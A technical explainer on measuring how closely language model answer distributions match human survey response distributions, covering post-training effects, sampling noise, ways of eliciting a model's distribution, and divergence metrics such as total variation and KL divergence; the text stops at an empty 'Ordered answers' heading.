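# Measuring how closely language model outputs match the distribution of human responses

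## What it means for a model to answer like people

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

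Like models, people vary in their answers. Researchers and companies now often question models in place of people, for instance to try out a survey or test a sales chatbot. Whether this works depends on how closely the model's answers resemble human ones. Resemblance has several aspects, and a model can match people in one and fail badly in another.

### Base models, post-training and preferences

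Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. The first produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Because people wrote most of that text, one can treat a base model as an estimate of what a person would be likely to say next in a given context. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) defends this view. But a base model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders.

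Post-training is any later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually has several parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of questions with good answers. In another part, developers reward the model for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, completed Lambert's sentence with two sentences about Bush and his dates in office, then stopped.

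Preference optimisation is the part of post-training that matters most here. It makes a model more likely to produce the outputs that raters, or a model of raters, prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score new answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

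*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the answer that raters preferred relative to the one they rejected. Both methods use data on which of two answers somebody liked better, and neither requires data on how often people would give each answer themselves.

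### The response distribution

A response distribution is the share of responses each possible answer gets when many people answer the same question, or when one model answers it many times. The American game show *Family Feud* is based on such distributions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses a question from the show in which 100 people named something, besides books, that people read. Magazines got 49 answers, newspapers 43, road signs 4 and billboards 2.

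Suppose a researcher asks a large group of people what they would like to drink, and 60% answer tea, 30% coffee and 10% water. The researcher then asks a model the same question a thousand times, and it answers tea every time. Tea is an ordinary answer, and a reader who saw any one of the thousand responses would have no reason to suspect a machine. But the distribution is wrong, because 40% of the people chose coffee or water and the model never did.

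The human percentages are specific to a question, a context and a population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the target as P(y | x, g), the probability of answer y given question x and reference group g, and ask that the model's probability be close to the human one. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, a set of tests built on economic games, personality surveys and other behavioural data, add a term for the circumstances, such as the instructions of an experiment. The drinks figures might hold for British adults at breakfast but not for the same adults at a wedding, or for Italians at any time of day.

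A claim that a model "answers like people" needs to specify which people, because a model can match a population's overall responses while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reverses these figures is off by 60 percentage points for each group, yet its pooled result is 50%, the same as the population's.

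### Three things people call human-likeness

In the loosest sense, a model answers like people if a person could have written each of its outputs, considered on its own. Argyle and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, mixed them with lists that survey respondents had written, and had 2,873 people evaluate them. The evaluators attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans, so GPT-3 did about as well as it could have by this standard.

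In a stricter sense, a model answers like people when it is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a model distributionally pluralistic. Many papers call this property distributional alignment, including Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*; the plainer term is distributional match. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, illustrate the difference with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The machine needs to imitate only one person, who may be easy to imitate. An early program did surprisingly well as a 13-year-old troublemaker. Aher and colleagues instead propose "Turing Experiments", which a program that always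 imitated the same teenager would fail because the model has to simulate a whole sample of participants.

In the most demanding sense, a model answers like people if its output predicts what a particular person would say. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this by building "digital twins" of real people. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes. Across participants, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20. On a 0-to-1 accuracy scale, the twins scored 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 that the same model scored with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

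In most cases, a model can have one of these properties without another. The model that always answers tea gives plausible individual answers but doesn't reproduce the spread of human answers. Another model could answer tea, coffee and water in exactly the right proportions but phrase every reply like "The respondent selects the beverage coffee", which nobody would mistake for a person's answer.

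Matching a group's distribution of responses is also a much weaker result than predicting each member's response. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out that randomly shuffling a set of predictions among people leaves the distribution unchanged but no longer matches predictions to the people they were made for.

Scoring models by how many individuals they predict correctly can favor the one with the worse distribution. In the drinks example, suppose one model predicts each person's choice by drawing at random from the correct 60/30/10 distribution. It will be right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The model that always answers tea will be right 60% of the time, although neither has any information about individual preferences.

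A model's ranking can depend on whether it is judged on predicting individuals or on matching the distribution of responses. Huang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.6 Sol came third and fourth at predicting individuals but ninth and eleventh at matching distributions. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, came second on distributions and eighteenth on individuals. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human responses, compared with 93% for Centaur. Training can also improve one ability while weakening the other. Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting how a given person departs from the average on a given question, which it already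 did poorly.

A model that predicted every person's answers perfectly would also reproduce the group's distribution, but current models are nowhere near that. In the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, model predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's answers around the average answer to each question. So for now, researchers have to test separately whether a model matches the distribution and whether it predicts individuals. Of 52 empirical papers that used models as stand-ins for people, Ahn and colleagues found that 35 checked only whether average answers agreed, 11 checked distributions and 6 checked individuals. Agreement on averages is weak evidence, because a model that always answers 4 on a seven-point scale would exactly match the average of a group in which half the people answer 1 and half answer 7.

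Argyle and colleagues started much of this work with "silicon samples", which are model-generated respondents given the backgrounds of real survey participants. They claimed that the model's responses correspond to those of groups, and wrote that this correspondence "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual."

### Two meanings of alignment

Researchers use the word "alignment" in two senses. In AI safety it usually means that a system complies with human preferences and values, while in work on simulation it means that a system behaves as humans do. A footnote in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes the two senses as distinct but related.

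Answering correctly and answering as people do can conflict directly. Aher and colleagues asked models to simulate people estimating obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With several of the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated participants gave perfectly correct answers (660 degrees Celsius for aluminium). Users want such answers from an assistant, but they are very unrealistic as a simulation of the public. Aher and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon, and the child used fingers and toes to calculate about 3,982 hours. Older models did not show this "hyper-accuracy distortion", so Aher and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training that makes models more truthful.

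Rafailov and colleagues argue that if half of all people believe a misconception, developers want an assistant that can recognise it, but certainly not one that asserts it in half of its answers. In a simulated opinion poll, however, half of the answers should assert it.

A model trained on human preferences will not necessarily resemble humans, because preference data record what people want to read rather than the distribution of what they would say. Binz and colleagues report that post-training generally moves models away from human behaviour.

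### Who needs a match

Matching the spread of human answers is most clearly needed in research that uses models as respondents. Models are cheaper and faster than human respondents, and Peng and colleagues note that they do not tire and can go through harmful or high-stakes scenarios without ethical risk. Jo imagines a Californian voter who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure that nobody has polled. These uses all depend on the model reproducing the spread of human answers. For example, a café owner who planned purchases from the model that always answers tea would buy nothing for the customers who want coffee.

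User simulators, models trained to play the human side of a conversation, need to produce both plausible individual messages and a realistic spread of decisions. Many developers instead prompt an ordinary model to play the part. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested prompted simulators on 2,790 real conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave the simulator each real conversation up to a certain point, asked for the customer's next message, and had another model classify the real and simulated messages in the same way.

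Real and simulated messages agreed closely for customers who went on to buy. Those who did not buy expressed resistance in 25.1% of real messages but 13.5% of simulated ones, and weighed up the offer in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. Simulated non-buyers asked about the price where real ones said "not now" and stopped. Asking about the price is sensible, but the simulated customers did it too often. A company relying on them could overrate pushy tactics, because they go on deliberating after a sales pitch far more often than real customers do (75% against 45%). The data come from a single service, and a model classified the messages, although the gap persisted when Chen switched to a classifier from a different model family.

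Binz and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists could practise difficult cases on simulated patients, and teachers could try out a curriculum on simulated learners. These simulations also seem to need variety, because a trainee who had met only the most typical patient would be poorly prepared for the rest.

A different reason is fairness. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) gave 25 models everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action and collected ten people's choices for each. Where people split almost evenly, all 25 models still favored one side with high confidence. This matters even when nobody is passing the model off as a person, because everyone who asks for advice may hear the same side of a real disagreement.

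Matching the distribution of human responses may not be the best way to represent a range of views. A model that recommends each option in proportion to its popularity still gives each user only one view, chosen arbitrarily. Sorensen and colleagues describe an alternative, "Overton pluralism", in which the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. They also note several drawbacks of matching. The model would express common but harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and its randomness would be a problem where developers need tight control. It is also hard to say whose distribution a general assistant like ChatGPT should match.

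When a question has a correct answer, there is usually little reason for a model to match people's answers. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) keeps similarity to human data as the standard for dialogue but drops it for mathematics, programming and symbolic logic, where it could penalise solutions that are correct and new. Even when there is a correct answer, the right standard depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks an assistant to add up a restaurant bill wants the right total, even if many people would get it wrong. But a developer who tests tutoring software on simulated pupils needs the model to make the same mistakes as real pupils, about as often as they do.

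## Obtaining the human distribution and the model's distribution

A researcher comparing a model with people has to construct both distributions. The human distribution is an estimate from a sample. The model's distribution depends on how the researcher asks for it, and the usual methods can differ even in which answer is most common.

### Choosing the people and the options

A human reference distribution is the response distribution of a named group, estimated from a sample and used as the target for the model's distribution. The choice of group can matter a great deal. Meister and colleagues cite a cross-national survey that asked whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Pakistan, 95% of respondents called it unacceptable, compared with 9% in Britain and 6% in Japan, so no single distribution could be close to all three.

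The people who answer a survey are rarely representative of the population. One remedy is to recruit to quotas. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults to reflect the country on age, gender, race, region, education and party. The other remedy is to weight the answers afterwards. Suppose young adults make up 20% of a population but only 10 of a pollster's 100 respondents. The pollster counts each young adult as two people and each other respondent as 0.89. If 80% of the young respondents and 40% of the rest drink coffee, weighting raises the estimated share of coffee drinkers from 44% to 48%.

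Weighting makes the estimate noisier because a few people can have a large influence on the result. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, and divide the sample size by it to get an effective sample size. Here the design effect is about 1.1, so the 100 interviews give about as much precision as 90 unweighted ones. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) add in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* that published results may also reflect a particular pollster's habits or the way it conducts interviews, and that allowing for sampling error does not remove these effects.

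A survey also records each person's view as one of a few options, so the researcher has to decide how to count people who fit none of them. If 40 people say yes, 40 say no and 20 don't know, the target is 40/40/20 or 50/50, depending on whether the researcher keeps the undecided. Either can be reasonable, but the researcher needs to treat the model's answers the same way. If the model often chooses "don't know" and the researcher has removed that option only from the human data, the model will seem to match people poorly.

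### The noise floor

Even a perfect model would not match a survey exactly, because another survey of the same population wouldn't either. Suppose a population is split exactly in half on a yes-or-no question, and two pollsters each interview 100 people at random. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which with two options equals the gap between the shares answering yes. Each poll's share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. Because the polls are independent, the difference between their shares has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.071. This difference is approximately normally distributed around zero, so its average size is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. The total variation distance between the two polls is therefore about 0.056 on average.

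That figure is the noise floor, the distance to expect between two samples of people from the same population. A model that scored 0.05 against one of these polls would match it as well as a second poll would. The floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it is 0.028 with 400 people in each poll and 0.113 with 25. It also rises with the number of options. With four equally popular options and 100 people in each poll, it is about 0.10.

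Sampling error is a problem for small subgroups. Meister and colleagues collected ratings of how likely people were to read each of 235 books, with about 18 raters per book in each demographic group. If a group's true opinions were spread evenly over the four possible ratings, a sample of 18 would be a distance of about 0.17 from the true distribution on average. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would therefore still score about 0.17, which would look like a sizeable failure on a large national poll.

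Researchers can allow for the noise in at least two ways. Bang and colleagues subtract the expected sampling variance from each model's error where they know the sample sizes. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) repeatedly draw a third of the human respondents and treat the result as the best score a model could reasonably reach.

People also don't always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same General Social Survey questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers matched. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins, reports a similar average of 81.72% across 17 tasks, although that figure includes partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. These figures are a sensible benchmark for predicting individuals, but they are much less informative about distributions, which stay the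 same if changes in people's answers cancel out.

### A model's error in units of respondents

A model's error can also be expressed as the number of randomly sampled people whose responses would give the same expected error. For a question with true shares θ₁, θ₂ and so on, Bang and colleagues define V as the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the options. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, summed over the options, so a model with an average squared error of G is "worth" r = V/G respondents. On a 60/40 question, V is 0.48, so a model with a squared error of 0.02 would be worth 24 people.

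Bang and colleagues asked sixteen models to estimate the percentage of a described population choosing each option. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were as accurate as samples of between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training, they were as accurate as samples of between 7 and 49. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate on both sets. On the older questions, giving every option an equal share was as accurate as a sample of about 4 respondents. Using another country's or population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a sample of about 10, which was better than any of the five open models.

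The averages hide large differences between surveys and between questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey but between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorised some of the published results. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error, so a worth of 23 guarantees very little about accuracy on any single question.

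Generating more simulated answers also does not help in the way that interviewing more people does. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), which proposed an earlier measure of this kind, explains that a researcher who generates ten thousand synthetic answers will get a very narrow confidence interval around the model's average, but the human average may lie well outside it. Combining models adds little, because they make the same mistakes. Bang and colleagues found that all sixteen models combined were worth 25 human respondents, while the best single model was worth 23.

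### Reading token probabilities

The most direct way to obtain a model's distribution is to read its next-token probabilities. The researcher writes a prompt with the question, lettered options and usually a description of the respondent or group, and asks for a single letter. The researcher then takes the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D and rescales them to add up to one. If the options are words, several tokens may stand for one answer, and the researcher has to add their probabilities. One call to the model gives the whole token-probability distribution, with no sampling noise.

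But many companies do not supply all the token probabilities. According to Ahnert and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and Meister and colleagues could get no probabilities for Anthropic's models. Some of the probability may also be on tokens that are not answers, such as the "My" of "My answer is" or the start of a refusal. Rescaling the answer probabilities to sum to one hides this, so a model that picks a letter 10% of the time and otherwise declines looks the same as a model that always picks one. Reasoning models give the letter after a long chain of reasoning, so its probabilities describe the answer given that one chain, and a second run might reach a different answer.

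Token probabilities also change with details that should not matter. Ahnert and colleagues gave ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families the same options as full text or as letters, each in the original and in reverse order. When the researchers took the option with the highest first-token probability as the answer, the largest models' agreement across the four formats was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.74 when they instead made the models write out one valid option. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier compared models' answers to a US census survey with the population's. Reordering the options was enough to push the models' answers towards an even split.

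Post-trained models tend to put most of their probability on one or two options. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution, can partly correct this. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, a 60/30/10 split becomes roughly 47/33/19, and as T approaches zero, the top answer's probability approaches 100%. Temperature doesn't change the order of the answers, so it cannot correct a model that ranks them wrongly.

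A correction fitted to other questions can bring a model's distribution closer to the human one. Bang and colleagues tested three small open models, averaging each model's probabilities over two option orders. The results were equivalent to 1.8, 3.9 and 1.3 respondents, less than the 4.4 for giving every option an equal share. They then fitted a temperature and an adjustment for options like "don't know", which the models chose too rarely. This raised the figures to 6.2, 7.0 and 7.1, though the corrected distributions partly reflect the researchers' adjustments as well as the models.

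### Repeated sampling

A researcher who cannot see the probabilities can ask the same question many times in separate calls and count the answers. When the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, the counts are just a noisy estimate of the token probabilities. But this method works with any model, including those that write a paragraph or reason before answering, and it records what a user would receive. It also shows refusals, although the researcher still has to decide whether to count them.

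Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at temperature 1 with persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a described person. Each persona specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. They made 50 calls for each of 100 pairs of a persona and an opinion question. The model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57% of the pairs. The answers should vary, because real people who share the same six attributes do not all agree.

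Jang and colleagues called the model once per question for each of 100 personas and pooled the answers. Across 100 questions, the total variation distance between the pooled answers and the human distribution was 0.46. They suspected that the personas might be the wrong mix of people, so they drew new ones from the survey's real respondents, using the survey's weights. This did not reduce the distance, which was 0.48.

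The model failed in the same way on tasks that required no knowledge of people's opinions. When told to output A 70% of the time and B 30%, it produced A in all 200 calls. It switched to B when the researchers swapped the percentages, so the instruction did affect its output. Raising the temperature to the permitted maximum of 2 could not have fixed this. On some of these tasks, the top two answers were 14 units apart in log-probability. Temperature divides that gap, and a 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17.

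In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models passed none of the statistical tests when they drew each value in a separate call. When asked for human heights with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, they produced heights with standard deviations between 1 and 6 centimetres. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that the order of the options also affects random choices. Models that had to pick at random from left, right, up, down and fire preferred "up", but they leaned towards "left" and "right" when the list was reordered.

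Jang and colleagues used this weakness as a partial remedy by varying the option order, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona from call to call, which cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variation was not just noise. Why changing the order should produce the right kind of variation remains unexplained.

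### Verbalised percentages

The third method is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option and use the numbers in its reply. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the estimates from one such call per question came within 0.22 of the human distribution, less than half the distance of the pooled personas.

Meister and colleagues made the standard comparison of the methods. Their benchmark has three datasets:

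- OpinionQA: 100 contentious questions from US opinion polls, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people.
- GlobalOpinionQA: 100 questions from international surveys on which countries disagree strongly.
- NYT Book Opinions: the 235 books, rated by 346 people, as a test of tastes that are not openly political.

They steered the models towards a group with either a persona prompt or five similar questions that included the group's real answer distributions. They obtained the models' distributions in three ways: from token probabilities, from percentages the models stated, and from a string of 30 simulated answers in a single reply. The table gives the total variation distance averaged over the datasets and both kinds of steering.

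| Model | Verbalised percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Verbalised answers did best for every model. All the token-probability results were worse than giving each option an equal share, which requires no knowledge and scores 0.363. The 30-answer strings include some sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

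Meister and colleagues also report a baseline of 0.707 for putting all the probability on the most common human answer, but that number is hard to accept as described. The distance in that case is one minus the share of the most common answer, so 0.707 would mean that the most common answer averaged only 29%. For the books, the two baselines contradict each other. The reported 0.700 implies a top share of 30%, and with four ratings, equal shares could then be at most 0.15 from the human distribution, but the reported distance is 0.223. The equal-shares baseline is safer to use.

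The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the other models from early 2024, so the ranking of models is only of historical interest. The ranking of methods has held up better. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that most general-purpose models still describe human distributions more accurately than they sample from them. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on four political surveys. Verbalised percentages gave good results for subgroups on all four, but they were much better than token probabilities only on the two German election surveys.

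Steering helped most where opinions were political. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's verbalised distance fell from 0.400 with no steering to 0.181 with a persona. On the books, Claude Opus's distance rose from 0.210 to 0.285 with a persona, and examples only brought it back to 0.207. However, each target was based on about 18 raters, which left little room to improve. Personas also led the models to stereotype. On average, they gave simulated Democrats a 25% chance of being very likely to read a given book, when the real figure was 12%. Real data from the same survey still help much newer models. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents on a set of weekly polls, 38 when its prompt included the results of three other questions, and 50 when it included half of the survey.

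The verbalised distribution is only a guess about other people. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to make the same guesses on the two American datasets, and the workers scored 0.250, close to the models' 0.204 to 0.259. Few social scientists would accept a survey in which participants guessed what others think. The verbalised distribution may also not match what the model produces. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model correctly identified the distribution it had been told to sample from in five of six common families, but its samples were still far from that distribution.

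### When the two distributions disagree

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) prompted three open models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B) to answer questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, as a typical respondent from each country. The verbalised and token-probability distributions had different most likely answers on 37% of the questions.

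The verbalised distributions matched the human ones more closely than the token probabilities did. They scored 0.843 to 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804, on a scale based on Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account and where 1 is a perfect match. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer, so the verbalised distributions scored better because their spread was closer to the human one. On a scale of entropy from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (all answers equally common), the human distributions averaged 0.77. The verbalised ones were slightly too flat at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated at 0.17 to 0.51.

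A model that spreads its percentages evenly over the options can score well by accident. When OLMo-3.1-32B gave its percentages with no country in the prompt, they matched Mongolians' answers better than those of any other country except the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread nearly evenly over the options, so any flat distribution will resemble them. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.863 for Mongolia, and the model scored 0.888. For the United States, equal shares would score 0.800, and the model scored 0.892. The model's match with Americans is much more impressive because it beats equal shares by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for Mongolia. Liu and colleagues do not rule out that the model's opinions are close to Mongolian ones, but the score gives little reason to think so.

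Their solution is to mix the two distributions:

D = w × (token probabilities) + (1 − w) × (verbalised percentages)

The fitting procedure chooses the weight w to keep D close to the verbalised distribution, but penalises any D whose top answer differs from the answer with the highest token probability. For example, a model's token probabilities might give coffee 90% and tea 10%, while the model says that people would choose tea 55%, coffee 35% and water 10%. Coffee becomes the top answer in the mixture D when w exceeds 0.2. At w = 0.3, D gives coffee 51.5%, tea 41.5% and water 7%.

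Liu and colleagues tested this with three more models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used. The verbalised distribution agreed with the model's top token on 71.6% of questions, and the mixture on 95.6%. The average total variation distance from people rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture's entropy was 0.73, close to the human entropy of 0.75, although the mixture was not fitted to match it. Changing the temperature of the token probabilities made little difference to the mixture, and the token probabilities alone were not clearly better than the mixture at any temperature.

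On the World Values Survey, the mixture moved Mongolia from second to tenth place for OLMo, and down by an average of 11 places across the six models. To check whether the new ranking was more sensible, Liu and colleagues compared it with how well the models answered questions about everyday culture in 11 of the countries. The mixture's scores tracked this knowledge better than the verbalised scores did in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, token probabilities alone did best in 4 of the 12, and 11 countries is a small sample.

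The mixture is useful for flagging scores that depend on a distribution being flat, but it is less convincing as a simulator of human responses. In the drinks example, if 60% of people choose tea, 30% coffee and 10% water, the verbalised distribution is 0.05 away from the human one and the mixture is 0.215 away. Mixing also changes only the researcher's summary of the model's answers, so anyone who asks the model the question will still get coffee nine times out of ten.

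### Which distribution is the model's behaviour?

Liu and colleagues call the token probabilities the model's behaviour and the verbalised percentages its knowledge. The argument for this is that token probabilities determine which answers the model gives. A simulated customer or survey respondent gives one answer at a time, so if a model states a 55/45 split but always picks the same side, all the simulated people will agree.

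But users mostly read sentences, not the probability of a single letter, and Ahnert and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's most likely first token often did not match the answer it wrote out. What users see also depends on the temperature, which they choose or have chosen for them. At temperature zero, a model with a 51/49 split behaves the same as one with a 99/1 split. Repeated sampling in the format and at the settings of the real application is therefore a better measure of behaviour, although it takes more compute and its results hold only for those settings.

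For some purposes, verbalised percentages are the output that matters. A campaign that wants an estimate of how a state will vote can use the stated percentages directly, even if the model could not act out the voters one by one. Meister and colleagues point out that a researcher who needs individual answers could pass the percentages to an ordinary random number generator. This gives the right spread on one question, but does not by itself make a simulated person's answers to twenty questions fit together. It also does not help with a conversation, where there is no list of options to draw from.

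The choice between sampling a model's answers and asking it for percentages can reverse a conclusion about the model. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models that sampled human distributions well generally described them well too, but the psychology-trained Centaur-70B ranked second when they sampled its answers and last when they asked it for percentages.

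## Scoring the distance between two answer distributions

Several common formulas express the gap between two distributions as a number, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In the drinks example, people answer tea, coffee and water in the proportions P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). We can compare three models with P: one always answers tea, one gives each drink an equal share (a uniform guess), and one answers 50% tea, 30% coffee and 20% water.

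### Total variation distance

With p for the human shares and q for the model's, the formula for total variation distance (TV) is:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For the always-tea model, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4. The uniform guess scores 0.267 and the 50/30/20 model scores 0.1. So the model that always gives the most popular answer is further from the human distribution than the uniform guess is.

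*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. If you pair each person with one of the model's answers so that as many pairs as possible agree, TV is the share of pairs that disagree. For the always-tea model, that share is 40 in 100.

TV weights every percentage point equally, even when the model never gives an answer that some people give. A model that answers tea 70% of the time, coffee 30% and never water scores 0.1, the same as the 50/30/20 model.

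### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the ratios between shares, so it is much more sensitive to missing answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The 50/30/20 model scores 0.040 and the uniform guess 0.201. If people give an answer that the model never gives, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens to the always-tea model and to the 70/30/0 model, no matter how closely it matches people on tea and coffee.

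*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) relates KL divergence to gambling. If a bookmaker sets odds from the model's shares and a gambler who knows the true shares bets optimally, KL(P‖Q) is the average growth per bet in the logarithm of the gambler's money. Against the 50/30/20 model, the money would grow by about 4% a bet. If the model instead gave tea a 100% share, the bookmaker would offer unlimited odds on coffee.

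The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), swaps the two distributions, so it weights each ratio by how often the model gives the answer. The always-tea model gets a finite score of 0.511 because the answers it never gives have zero weight. The reverse divergence becomes infinite when the model gives an answer that nobody in the human sample gave, which can easily happen with a small sample.

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that reversing the order of the distributions in KL divergence could change a study's conclusion. Suppose one model answers 66/33/1, which gives water almost no probability, and another answers 45/30/25, which is too flat. KL(P‖Q) is 0.144 for the first model and 0.081 for the second, so the flatter model scores as closer. KL(Q‖P) is 0.071 for the first and 0.100 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

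Infinite scores are also a practical problem. In *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark of 20 datasets of human answers and choices, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had models write their estimates as whole percentages, so an estimate of 0.4% could become zero. A researcher can replace zeros with a small number, but the score then depends heavily on that number. If the always-tea model gives coffee and water 0.1% each, KL(P‖Q) is 1.87. If it gives them one in a million each, KL(P‖Q) is 4.63, while TV barely changes. This is one reason Hu and colleagues chose TV.

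The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The always-tea model scores 0.164, the uniform guess 0.053 and the 50/30/20 model 0.011. Readers need to check which version a paper uses, because the maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms, and some papers, including *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. Taking the square root changes the 50/30/20 model's score from 0.011 to 0.104, which makes the same model look much worse.

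JSD and TV usually give similar rankings. Hu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between them, though GPT-4.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on TV and slightly worse on JSD.

The chi-square divergence, Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, penalizes a model more heavily than JSD does for giving a rare answer too often, because it divides each squared difference by the human share, pᵢ. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in security surveys and found consistently better agreement on JSD than on chi-square, because the models gave rare options too much weight. Suppose people split 50/49/1 across three answers and a model splits 45/49/6. The framework's agreement scores would be about 0.99 for 1 − JSD and 0.80 for 1/(1 + χ²).

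### Ordered answers

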